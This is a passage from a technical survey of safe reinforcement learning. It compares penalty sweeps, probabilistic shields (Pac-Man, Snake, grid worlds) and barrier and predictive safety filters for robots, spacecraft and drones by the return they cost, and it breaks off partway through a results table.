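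Mixing policies closes the gap. If a fair coin toss before each episode decides whether to run the safe policy or the risky one, the average cost is 20 and the average return is 75, which is 15 more than the middle policy's return at the same cost. The middle policy is therefore no longer on the front once mixtures are allowed. The survey proves more generally that for any policy below the line between two neighbouring hull policies, some mixture of the two dominates it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) finds that weighted sums recover the whole front if policies may be random, but can miss parts of it if they may not. The agent also doesn't have to randomise over whole policies. In a setting with long-run average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a policy that randomises in at most one state can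 reach any point between two neighbouring corners of the front.

A fixed weight still doesn't determine which mixture to use. At λ = 1.25 every mixture of the safe and risky policies scores 50, whether or not it meets the budget, so the experimenter has to work out the proportions from the two end points.

Randomising can also be unacceptable, as in the survey's example of choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss. In the example here, half the episodes of the mixture average 40 unsafe steps, which puts anyone near the robot during those episodes at risk. The mixture also has no certificate, even if the safe policy has one.

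### Cliffs in SafeLife and HASARD

An early sweep of the penalty weight found almost no intermediate trade-offs between reward and side effects. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced simulated worlds full of patterns of living cells, where agents are scored on their reward and the side effects they cause. In 2020, Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reported sweeps of the side-effect penalty on three SafeLife tasks.

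When the task was to remove patterns, penalties below about 0.35 had little effect on performance or safety. Just above that, performance fell quickly and safety also got worse. Side effects dropped to near zero only at higher penalties, where the agent gave up on reward. Agents in the middle range are dominated by those with smaller penalties, so the usable front contains only capable agents that cause side effects and idle agents that cause almost none.

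Results were worse on the other two tasks. In pattern creation, every agent in the sweep had a lower combined score than an agent that does nothing. In navigation, larger penalties reduced side effects, but they remained substantial. No agent reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones. Weights & Biases concluded that when the trade-off is this abrupt, researchers need new training techniques rather than a better penalty.

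Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, found both gradual and abrupt trade-offs in a single benchmark. HASARD has six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which agents see only the screen. One of the tested methods, PPOCost, subtracts cost times a fixed scale from the reward. Tomilin and colleagues tried four scales on the easiest level of each task. Each cell below gives return, then cost:

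| Task | Scale 0.1 | Scale 0.5 | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armament Burden | 16.4 / 9.1 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0 / 0.04 |
| Volcanic Venture | 129 / 92 | 42 / 19 | 26 / 6.0 | 18 / 2.1 |
| Remedy Rush | 95 / 50 | 57 / 23 | 18 / 6.0 | 0 / 0.03 |
| Collateral Damage | 110 / 41 | 87 / 33 | 65 / 25 | 30 / 8.6 |
| Precipice Plunge | 610 / 408 | 442 / 399 | 197 / 2.3 | 203 / 1.2 |
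| Detonator's Dilemma | 35 / 13 | 28 / 10 | 18 / 6.4 | 0.57 / 0.20 |

The same penalty scale has very different effects across environments. Raising it from 0.1 to 2 leaves more than a quarter of the return in Collateral Damage and none in Remedy Rush. In Precipice Plunge, where the agent earns reward for descending a cave and incurs cost for fall damage, cost drops abruptly from 399 to 2.3 between scales of 0.5 and 1, probably because the agent switches from leaping to taking the stairs.

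Scale 1 is also dominated on Precipice Plunge, where scale 2 gives more return at lower cost, though the difference is small and may well be noise. PPOCost did better than both in the benchmark's main results, which also use a scale of 1, with a return of 238 at a cost of 0.69. In the sweep, at a scale of 0.1, it collected 2.5 times the return reported for unconstrained PPO on this task, at lower cost. The sweep and the main results therefore don't seem to share the same conditions. The trend within the sweep is informative, but its points shouldn't go on the same plot as the main results.

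Later results suggest that the early HASARD methods were some distance from the best achievable trade-off between reward and cost. Yu and colleagues report that their method met the cost budget in all six settings they tested and, in several, achieved both higher reward and lower cost than the human baseline.

### The certified layer and its margin

A certified layer normally contributes one point, at zero cost. If the safe policy in the three-policy example is the certified one, its return of 50 against 100 makes the layer look far worse to a reader who ignores cost, although neither of the other policies dominates it. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) reports such a point from a Safety Gym experiment, in which its method took no unsafe actions while CPO and both Lagrangian baselines took some as they learned.

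Penalty sweeps are a poor guide to the return possible at zero cost, because learners' returns tend to collapse there. HASARD has a strict version in which a violation ends the episode or wipes out most of the agent's progress. In this version, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 1.15 or less on five of the six tasks, although Tomilin and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent can always avoid cost.

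When a front's axes are, say, speed and energy use, deleting its unsafe policies does not generally leave the best safe ones, as *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A safe policy may be missing from the front only because an unsafe one dominated it.

An engineer can also trace a curve for a safety layer by varying its margin. For the robot with 4 m of foresight, certifying for braking at 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s² gives crossing times of 35.4, 28.9 and 25 seconds. All three settings have zero cost because the robot never collides, so only the fastest is undominated. The curve leaves zero cost once the assumed braking exceeds the 2 m/s² that the brakes can deliver, because the certificate is then false. If the engineer assumes 3 m/s², the robot drives at 4.9 m/s and crosses in 20.4 seconds, but it needs 6 m to stop and hits any obstacle in its way.

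Some shields let the engineer choose the permitted risk, so each point on the curve has its own guarantee. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a shield for a chosen probability p of reaching an unsafe state, and proves that every policy inside it that acts on the shield's current state alone respects that limit. Heck and colleagues offer two versions of a shield with an adjustable threshold. The optimistic version evaluates the current run as if the policy took the safest actions in all other possible runs, and the pessimistic version as if it took the most dangerous ones. In their coin-toss example, the optimistic shield would allow the fatal action in both states because each alone adds only 0.5 to the risk, but a policy that took it in both would be certain to end in disaster. Only the pessimistic version keeps the total risk within the threshold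 whatever the policy does.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows why comparing filters at a single margin can mislead. In the paper's simulations, a robot arm carries objects past a charged battery, which a metal object can short-circuit if it comes close to both terminals at once. One filter rejects actions that bring the object near both terminals, and a more conventional one rejects actions that bring it near either. Neither has a proof of safety, but both have an adjustable margin. When Cao and colleagues varied each filter's margin and plotted task success against the share of episodes with a hazard, the two curves were nearly identical. A comparison at 40 mm alone would make the second filter look far more conservative, because it would have rejected 41.9% of the unfiltered policy's actions and the first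 3.7%.

The filter's fallback after rejecting an action mattered much more. Holding the arm still lowered the success rate by about 0.3 compared with moving it away from the terminals, and did not reduce the hazard. Two fallbacks that stayed closer to the original command left more hazard than moving away did.

The comparison also depends on the distance that counts as a hazard. Cao and colleagues used 20 mm for their main curves. When they rescored one set of episodes at 50 mm, the order of the two filters reversed, and the first had hazards in 55% of episodes and the second in 44%.

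## Shields in games and grid worlds: when safety raises the score

In the games and grid worlds where researchers have tested shields, shielded agents often score higher than unshielded ones, even though a safety layer only removes options and so can't raise the best attainable return. The difference comes mostly from how these games count failure and how poorly the unshielded agents play.

### From a water tank to Pac-Man

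*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. Its running example is an agent that controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and every valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The paper treats this as a game against an environment that may always make the worst possible move. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with no outflow.

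This calculation uses no probabilities. In a game like Pac-Man, where ghosts move partly at random, guarding against every possible move can leave the player with no useful action, or none at all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore block actions according to their calculated risk. They build the shield in four steps:

1. **Model the opponents.** They watch each ghost in small mazes and count how often it takes each turn, given roughly where Pac-Man is. The counts become probabilities.
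2. **Leave out whatever doesn't affect safety.** The dots that Pac-Man eats matter for the score but not for whether a ghost catches it. Without them, the model of the classic maze shrinks from about 10^50 states to about 10^12.
3. **Compute the risk of each action.** A model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities in such models, finds the chance that a ghost catches Pac-Man within the next ten steps if it takes this action and then plays as safely as possible.
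4. **Block the risky actions.** The shield allows an action only if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

The threshold δ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing. At 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the lowest available risk, so if the safest action has a 2% risk, the shield allows one with 4%, and if the safest has a 40% risk, it allows one with 80%. If some action has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action that has some. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action available, while an absolute threshold might block them all.

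Jansen and colleagues look only ten steps ahead because over an unlimited horizon the probability of capture is often 1 whatever Pac-Man does, and because errors in the ghost model accumulate. Even with this limit, the shield for their largest maze took more than five hours to compute on a single processor core.

Heck and colleagues point out that shields like this one, which judge each action separately, don't guarantee any overall level of safety. An agent that accepts a 1% risk at each of 100 decisions will fail in about 63% of its games. Step 3 is also optimistic, because the agent may not play as safely as possible afterwards.

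### Higher scores without wins

Pac-Man earns 10 points per dot and loses 1 point per step. Clearing the maze adds 500 points and being caught subtracts 500. Jansen and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 300 games, with and without the shield, and report averages over training:

| Maze size | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
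| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Every game ends in a win or a capture, so turning a capture into a win is worth 1,000 points. With one ghost, the extra wins account for 800 of the 895 points the shield added. With two ghosts, they account for 360 of 450, and with three, 60 of 180.

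With four ghosts, they account for none of the 469 points. The agent still lost practically every game, but it stayed alive longer. It collected about 840 points per game before a ghost caught it, net of the time penalty, compared with about 370 without the shield. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a shield that looks ten steps ahead can't stop the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man before it finishes the maze. By the time the danger is within ten steps, even the safest move may lead to a loss.

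A shield can therefore raise the score without raising the success rate, the share of games won. The shield improved the score about as much against four ghosts as against two, but it raised the success rate tenfold in one maze and left it unchanged in the other.

In the second experiment, a forklift collects packages in a warehouse and has to avoid other forklifts, with the same 500-point bonus and penalty. Jansen and colleagues varied how many of the crossings near the exit the shield covered. Without a shield, the agent scored −186 and succeeded in 16% of episodes. These figures rose to −28 and 31% with two crossings covered, and to 420 and 71% with eight. Covering more than eight had very little further effect, presumably because the traffic concentrates near the exit. Additional successes account for 550 of the 606 points gained with eight crossings, so the score reflects success much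 better here.

The unshielded Pac-Man agent played very poorly, winning only 4% of its games against a single ghost in the smallest maze. Its inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and two warnings about nearby ghosts, while the shield had a model of how the ghosts move and looked ten steps ahead. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of this extra information together with the effect of blocking actions. An unshielded agent that could plan with the same ghost model would be a fairer baseline, but Jansen and colleagues didn't test one.

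### When the reward already prices failure

A little arithmetic shows when a shield will raise the score. Suppose an agent earns T points on average apart from any penalty for failing, fails in a share q of its episodes, and loses F points each time. Its return is

R = T − Fq

A shield that lowers the failure probability q by Δq and the task reward T by ΔT raises the expected return whenever FΔq is greater than ΔT, where F is the failure penalty. With a penalty of 500 points, preventing one failure every ten episodes adds an average of 50 points per episode. The agent usually gains more than this, because failure also ends the episode and stops it from earning further points. The shield raised the score against four ghosts in this way.

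A reward of this kind also shrinks the first of the three gaps, the return lost to the safety requirement itself. If being caught loses the player 500 points, the best possible player will mostly avoid it even without a shield. A weak baseline's shortfall can then more easily outweigh the three gaps.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses two-player Snake to separate the shield's effect during training from its effect during play. The method computes the shield during the game, while the snake moves towards the next crossing. The agent can choose any action the shield does not block, whereas model predictive shielding switches to a fixed backup policy. A simple learner won 96 of 100 games with the shield and 54 without it.

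They then trained neural networks in a version that rewards cutting off the other snake, with 100 points for a win and −100 for a loss. Each finished agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. The table gives average reward:

| Training | Play without shield | Play with shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Shield | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 60.3 | 97.5 |

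When given a shield, the agent trained without one did about as well as the agents trained with one. When the shield was removed, the agents trained with it did considerably worse than the agent trained without it. The higher scores therefore come mainly from the shield's corrections during play rather than from better learned policies. A shielded agent's score reflects the agent and shield together, so it isn't a good measure of how the agent would do alone.

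Könighofer and colleagues also found that, with a more cautious agent, a shield that blocked any action with more than a 1% risk scored slightly lower in training than one that allowed up to 50%. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave its opponent time to finish first. Both shielded agents still did better than the unshielded one.

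### A shield with a bound on total risk

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the total risk an agent can accumulate across its actions by making it divide its remaining permitted risk among the possible outcomes of each action.

Suppose the agent has a 5% allowance for failure left, and an action leads to a corridor with probability 0.9 and to a ledge with probability 0.1. Even the most careful agent fails 30% of the time from the ledge, so the agent must reserve 0.1 × 30%, or 3 percentage points, for that outcome. The other 2 points allow it a failure probability of 2% / 0.9, or about 2.2%, if it reaches the corridor. If careful play from the ledge failed 60% of the time, the action would need 6 points, more than the agent has left, so it couldn't take that action.

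The experiments compare PPO behind this shield with unshielded PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The shielded agent stayed within its bound throughout training and testing on every task.

| Task | Permitted risk | Return behind the shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Media streaming | 0.001 | Below 0, the maximum |
| Colour bomb (two versions) | 0.05 | About 1, the maximum |
| Bridge crossing (two versions) | 0.01 | About 1, the maximum |
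| Pacman, one ghost | 0.01 | Higher than PPO-Lagrangian and CPO |

In the colour bomb and bridge tasks, an agent crosses a grid with bombs or lava on it, sometimes slips in a random direction, and earns 1 point for reaching a goal. The direct route across the lava is too risky, so the shielded agent has to find a detour. The shield still does not seem to lower the score, partly because the reward is the same however long the agent takes.

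Because of the detour, shielded PPO learned much more slowly on the bridges than unshielded PPO, which settled on its route almost immediately. Shielded PPO still needed at most 100,000 steps on any task.

Media streaming is the only task where the paper describes a trade-off between safety and reward. The agent loses a point whenever its data buffer is empty, and it may refill the buffer at the fast rate in at most 20 of 40 steps. Twenty fast and twenty slow steps bring in 20 packets on average, while up to 28 leave, so obeying the limit can sometimes leave the buffer empty. The reward function doesn't penalize exceeding the limit, so preventing violations doesn't offset the lost reward.

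The shielded agent also beat PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on every task. Those two seemed to learn to satisfy the constraint, but not how to earn reward within it. This is consistent with the difficulty budgeted learners have when the budget is close to zero. The set-up may have made it worse, because PPO-Lagrangian started with a penalty weight of 10 in tasks where the total reward is often 1, so a violation initially counted ten times as much as reaching the goal.

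When the permitted risk was raised to 0.5, CPO found the best policy in media streaming and the simpler colour bomb task, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian still didn't converge on either task. On the bridges and the harder colour bomb task, neither algorithm converged within a million steps. The shielded agent also had an advantage because its shield started with the probabilities that matter for safety.

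### When the shield has to learn the probabilities

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) remove that advantage in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They give the shield the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The shield estimates each probability from the agent's experience, with an interval around it, and the default version uses the worst case within those intervals. They recompute the shield after every 1,000 episodes.

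In the default setting, the shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows any action whose probability is within one percentage point of the safest action's. For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues also train one agent without a shield and another with an "oracle" shield, which applies the same rule using the true probabilities.

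The gravity task rewards an agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, with the risk of being dragged in. These are averages over 100 repetitions:

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield with estimated probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The two shielded agents are about equally safe, so the difference of 11.6 between them measures the loss from not knowing the probabilities. This is slightly more than half of the total loss of 22.1. The other 10.5 comes from the safety requirement, any conservatism that remains with a true model, and differences in learning.

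Model error probably doesn't account for all of the 11.6, because the agent also has to relearn part of its task whenever the shield changes. Updating the shield every 250 episodes cut the reward to −2.3, with no unsafe episodes, while updating it every 1,500 raised the reward to 11.0, with 3.5% of episodes unsafe. If outdated estimates were the main problem, more frequent updates should have raised the reward.

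The shields lower the score here, whereas in Pac-Man they raised it. Brorholt and colleagues penalise violations during training but leave the penalty out of the reward they plot. The final scores evidently exclude it too, or at least exclude any large penalty, since an agent that fails in almost every episode scores highest. Subtracting just over 11 points for each unsafe episode would put the agent with the oracle shield ahead of the unshielded one, and subtracting just over 23 would do the same for the adaptive shield. The agents' behaviour would not change, so whether a shield raises or lowers the return here depends on how the score counts violations.

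Lookahead matters as much as the model. Brorholt and colleagues varied it for the adaptive shield. The crossroads task offers a safe road and a more rewarding one with a deferred risk, both 100 steps long. Each cell gives reward, then the share of unsafe episodes:

| Steps of lookahead | Gravity | Crossroads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 24.6 / 47.1% | 9.57 / 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.2 / 21.5% | 9.57 / 40.1% |
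| 50 | 19.4 / 13.2% | 9.57 / 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.6 / 6.9% | 9.57 / 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.3 / 4.0% | 5.12 / 0% |
| 200 | 1.2 / 1.5% | 5.12 / 0% |

At the crossroads, a shield with 75 or fewer steps of lookahead does not change the agent's behavior. In the gravity task, longer lookahead gradually improves safety but lowers reward. With 50 steps, the adaptive shield roughly matches the oracle shield's reward but has almost three times as many unsafe episodes. Not knowing the probabilities can therefore reduce either reward or safety, depending on the lookahead the designer chooses.

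The results for the other tasks are more mixed. In an aircraft task, the adaptive shield achieved slightly more reward than the oracle shield by allowing slightly more risk. The agent visited high-reward routes more often, which narrowed their intervals and made them look safer than unexplored routes.

The adaptive shield also does not fully protect the agent during training, because 5% of the agent's actions are random and bypass the shield. Brorholt and colleagues chose this deliberately. When they confined exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks. Using a single best estimate of each probability instead of an interval does not solve the problem either, since Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built that way do not guarantee safety.

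### Shielding whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the lookahead without a model of how the environment changes. The agent drives through a simulated city and chooses among options, which are behaviours lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction on the left. A neural network learns from experience how likely each option is to finish without a violation. The shield makes unsafe options less likely to be chosen but doesn't rule them out, so it gives no certificate.

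Reaching the goal earns 1 point, discounted for the time taken, and a violation ends the episode with no points. On the larger of two maps, only three kinds of agent consistently reached the goal, all of which chose among options: an unshielded agent, a Lagrangian agent and the agent with the new shield. With a network that learned during training, the shield had 87% fewer violations than the unshielded agent and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian one, and its return was close to the best possible. A network trained beforehand brought violations close to zero, but it requires a separate phase of data collection, and the comparison probably doesn't include violations from that phase.

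An older shield that checks one step at a time also had few violations on this map, but its agent never reached the goal. The shield may not be the cause, because unshielded PPO also failed when it had to choose every step separately. On the smaller map, where the car sometimes repeats its last move regardless of the agent's choice, both shielded agents learned to reach the goal. The option shield had 75% fewer violations there than the one-step shield, or 98% fewer with the network trained beforehand.

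Ascari and colleagues also tried penalizing violations in the reward. On the large map they tested six penalties between 0.1 and 1 point, and the agent's return was zero with every one of them. Even the smallest penalty, a tenth of the value of the goal, kept the agent from learning to reach it.

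## Barrier and predictive filters, from car following to a flying drone

A shield for Pac-Man can check every possible move, but a filter for a car or drone has to cover a continuous range of actions, such as changes in speed or thrust. Barrier filters do this with a formula, and predictive filters search for a safe plan. With both, the lost return depends heavily on how cautious the designer makes the filter and on whether the agent trained with it.

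### A speed limit that falls near the wall

In the simplest barrier filter, the barrier function h may fall no faster than α times its current value, where α is a positive number. With u for the executed action and u(agent) for the proposed one, the filter's problem is:

minimise ‖u − u(agent)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose a robot is 4 m from a wall and its agent commands a speed of 4 m/s towards it. Let h be the distance to the wall, and assume the robot can change speed instantly. At speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes a speed limit, v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 4 m/s when it is 4 m away, 2 m/s at 2 m and 1 m/s at 1 m. It gets ever closer to the wall but never touches it.

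The table shows how long the robot takes to get within 0.4 m of the wall:

| Filter | Time | Time lost | Share of the trip with the filter active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9 s | – | 0% |
| α = 2 | 1.3 s | 0.4 s | 62% |
| α = 1 | 2.3 s | 1.4 s | almost 100% |
| α = 0.5 | 4.6 s | 3.7 s | 100% |

With α = 2, the speed limit exceeds 4 m/s until the robot is 2 m from the wall, so the first 2 m take 0.5 s as usual. After that the distance shrinks exponentially, and the rest takes ln(2/0.4)/2, or 0.8 s. With α = 1, the limit slows the robot from the start.

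The filter is active for almost the whole trip at both α = 1 and α = 0.5, but the robot loses more than twice as much time at α = 0.5. The share of steps corrected is therefore nearly the same for both settings, despite the difference in lost time. The average size of the correction does differ (2.4 m/s and 3.2 m/s, respectively), but it reflects the lost time only because every correction in this example directly slows the robot down.

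In other tasks, constant intervention may be harmless. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained agents to stabilise a simulated drone behind several versions of a barrier filter. One version changed about 99% of the agent's actions and another changed less than 2%, but both gave a return of 222.

*LBA-CBF* (2026) measures correction size by adding up the squared corrections over a whole trip, so the total depends on the route. The paper therefore compares filters only on the 13 starting positions from which every method completed the task safely, leaving out methods that never succeeded.

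A larger α makes the robot faster, but braking ability and the filter's update rate limit how large α can be on a real robot. When the limit begins to slow a robot moving at its full speed of 4 m/s, the robot has to brake at 4α m/s², which is already 8 m/s² at α = 2. If the filter updates ten times a second, the robot travels 0.4 m between updates at full speed. With α = 20, the filter would still allow 4 m/s at 0.25 m from the wall, and the robot would hit the wall before the next update.

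### A pendulum and a line of cars

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined a barrier filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. Their condition applies to separate time steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state)

where η lies between 0 and 1, so h may lose at most a share η of its value per step. For the robot with ten updates a second, η = 0.2 gives the same speed limit as α = 2.

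In the first task, the agent balances a pendulum that has to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter starts with a model that overstates the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. During training, a statistical model estimates the resulting error and its range of uncertainty, and the filter guards against errors within that range. Its guarantee therefore holds with high probability, not certainty. In the second task, the agent drives the fourth of five cars in a line and tries to save fuel, while the filter keeps the cars at least 2 m apart.

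The filtered agents had no safety violations in either task. Without the filter, the pendulum often swung far outside its limits, and almost all car-following trials had collisions, even late in training.

Cheng and colleagues show returns only as curves. On the pendulum, both filtered agents quickly came close to the best possible return and did much better than the unfiltered ones. In the car task, filtered TRPO also beat unfiltered TRPO. DDPG never learned to drive well with or without the filter, but it stayed safe when filtered.

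Some unfiltered TRPO runs eventually matched the filtered ones, so the average advantage came from faster and more reliable learning. Some of this advantage may be due to the rest of the method, which includes a model of the system and a second neural network that learns to reproduce earlier corrections. Cheng and colleagues added this network because the learning algorithm would otherwise keep improving a policy that the filter never let the system follow.

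In the pendulum task, the first policy pushed the pendulum to the edge of the safe region, where the filter held it. The last policy brought the pendulum upright, in the middle of the safe region, without any corrections from the filter.

### Loosening and tightening the filter

*GCBF+* (2024) trains neural networks to provide both a barrier function and a policy for large groups of robots, without a formal proof of safety. The paper varies α from 0.01 to 100. At α = 0.01 fewer robots reached their goals, and at α = 100 fewer stayed safe. Between 0.1 and 10 the results barely changed.

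A barrier function designed by hand was much more sensitive to α. With α = 0.1 it was about as safe as the learned one, but many robots failed to reach their goals. With a larger α, it required corrections beyond what the robots' motors could deliver, and safety fell. The learned policy may tolerate a wider range of α because it was trained with the barrier condition, whereas the hand-designed filter corrected a controller that did not account for it.

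A large α failed differently on the humanoid robot in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026). With an extra allowance for model error, the filter prevented all collisions up to α = 30. From α = 35, its commands jittered so badly near the boundary that collisions returned. Without the allowance, the collision ratio stayed at about 50% regardless of α.

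These experiments don't report return, but *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (Yang and Ben-Larbi, 2026) does. Its simulated spacecraft has to turn to a new direction without pointing its telescope at a bright object such as the Sun. Yang and Ben-Larbi trained one agent without a filter but with a penalty for pointing into or near the forbidden zone. They then ran 10,000 simulations without a filter and with each of two settings of a barrier filter.

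The barrier function subtracts a stopping distance from the distance to the forbidden zone:

h = distance − (closing speed)² / 2μ

This is the same formula as for a braking car, with μ as the assumed deceleration. The certificate allows μ to be at most 0.0025. Choosing 0.0001 instead assumes that the spacecraft brakes only 1/25 as hard, which cuts the permitted closing speed at any distance to a fifth.

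| | No filter | μ = 0.0025 | μ = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average return | 7,282 | 7,233 | 6,373 |
| Time to settle on target | 27.8 s | 28.5 s | 37.2 s |
| Failed to settle | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |
| Entered the forbidden zone | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |

The less cautious filter reduced return by 0.7%, and the more cautious one by 12.5%. Both prevented every violation, so the extra 860 points lost with the second filter brought no measurable gain in safety. Because the agent was the same throughout, the difference is due to the filter's setting, not learning.

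The 0.7% may slightly understate how much the filter slows the spacecraft. The reward includes the penalty for entering the forbidden zone, so preventing violations offsets some of the reward lost to slower turns.

### Adding a filter to a finished policy

Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, say an advantage of barrier filters is that an agent can train without considering safety at all. The spacecraft agent lost little return when it received its filter after training, but it had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone in 97% of cases. An agent that depends on unsafe behaviour can lose almost all its return when it receives a filter after training.

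Kushwaha and Biron tested this with policies trained using SAC without regard for safety. Their filter predicts motion with a Koopman model, which uses extra variables to make complicated motion approximately linear, and adds a margin for the model's errors. After training, they tried several margins on new episodes and accepted one only if a statistical test showed, at 95% confidence, that at most 5% of episodes would be unsafe. This certificate is weaker than a proof for every step because it covers whole episodes and allows some to fail.

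These are average returns for the policies that passed with the filter:

| Tasks | Without filter | With filter added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 138 | 133 |
| Flying a drone | 219 | 219 |
| Walking and running under a speed limit | 7,267 | 543 |

The walking and running robots earn reward for moving forward, and without a filter they broke the speed limit on about 90% of steps or more, so some of their 93% loss is due to the limit itself. But policies trained with a penalty for speeding averaged 2,716 points when they passed the same safety test without a filter. At least 2,100 of the roughly 6,700 lost points are therefore due to the filter's caution and its poor fit with policies that learned to run fast, rather than to the safety requirement.

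Agents trained with the filter, using margins that passed the test, averaged 318 on the walking task and 1,878 on the running task. That is about twice the return of policies given the filter only after training, but still well below 2,716. Kushwaha and Biron found that their model predicts contact between feet and ground poorly, so the filter needs large margins, and the certified robots are safe largely because they move slowly. An earlier version of their paper claimed formal safety at no loss of performance, but they withdrew that claim after repeating every experiment.

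Their filter also failed on a task where a wheeled robot runs along a corridor. To avoid a wall, the robot has to turn before driving away, but the filter looks only one step ahead. The robot was unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for a Lagrangian agent without a filter. Larger margins did not help, because no single action could satisfy them.

### Planning ahead, and chattering

A predictive safety filter can handle a manoeuvre like this if its plan is long enough, because it searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a safe place. However, the standard version minimises only the next correction. It may therefore let a drone fly right up to a boundary and then make a large correction, which leads to chattering if the agent doesn't account for the filter.

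Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) point out in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* that chattering can affect safety as well as performance. The certificate depends on a model of the drone and a bound on the model's error, and engineers may not have tested either with such rapid changes in the commands.

Their remedy is to minimise the sum of the next M corrections. The filter simulates what the agent would do over those steps and intervenes earlier and more gently. On a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone, planning for ten corrections instead of one cut the oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. Penalising every rapid change in the commands would also make flight smoother, but the filter would then alter safe actions too.

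They also proposed a metric for chattering, the norm of the rate of change of the inputs:

√( Σ ‖(u(k) − u(k−1)) / δt‖² )

where u(k) is the command at step k, δt is the length of a step, and the sum runs over the whole flight. Suppose a drone receives 25 tilt commands a second for 15 seconds. If the command flips between +0.1 and −0.1 radians at every step, the metric is about 97. If it swings smoothly between the same values every 7.5 seconds, the metric is about 1.

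The value grows with the length of the flight and depends on the kind of command, so it can be compared only within a single experiment. It also includes jerky commands that the agent gives and the filter passes unchanged.

### Three changes to training

A longer planning horizon changes the filter, but the agent can also adapt. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested three changes to the training of a PPO agent that flies a Crazyflie:

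1. **Filtered actions.** The filter corrects the agent's actions during training as well as afterwards. The training data pair each proposed action with the result of the corrected one, so the agent learns what its proposals achieve once the filter has acted on them.
2. **Correction penalties.** The reward falls by w‖u(proposed) − u(executed)‖², where w is a weight. Unlike a penalty for violations, this warns the agent before anything goes wrong, and a more dangerous proposal usually loses more points.
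3. **Safe resets.** Each training episode begins at a random position from which the filter can find a safe plan. If it finds none, the simulator draws another position.

The second change, a correction penalty, can make training succeed where it would otherwise fail. A filter may turn many different proposals into the same executed action, so the agent can't tell which proposal was better. In Kushwaha and Biron's pole-balancing tasks, this stopped learning completely in four of ten runs. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the possible actions to a single action. With the penalty, proposals further from the safe range scored worse, so the agent could tell them apart, and all four runs recovered.

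*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) drops the filter and keeps only the penalty, giving simulated cars at a junction a lower reward whenever their actions break the barrier condition. This avoids solving an optimisation problem for many interacting cars at every step, but nothing stops an unsafe action.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues first tested their three changes in simulation. The drone had to follow a figure of eight in 5 seconds and could earn at most 250 points, one per step. The comparison policies trained without a filter, with four different penalties for breaking a constraint. Each training method had five seeds and 100 starting positions. The filter was active in the first column of results and absent in the second:

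| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input change with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
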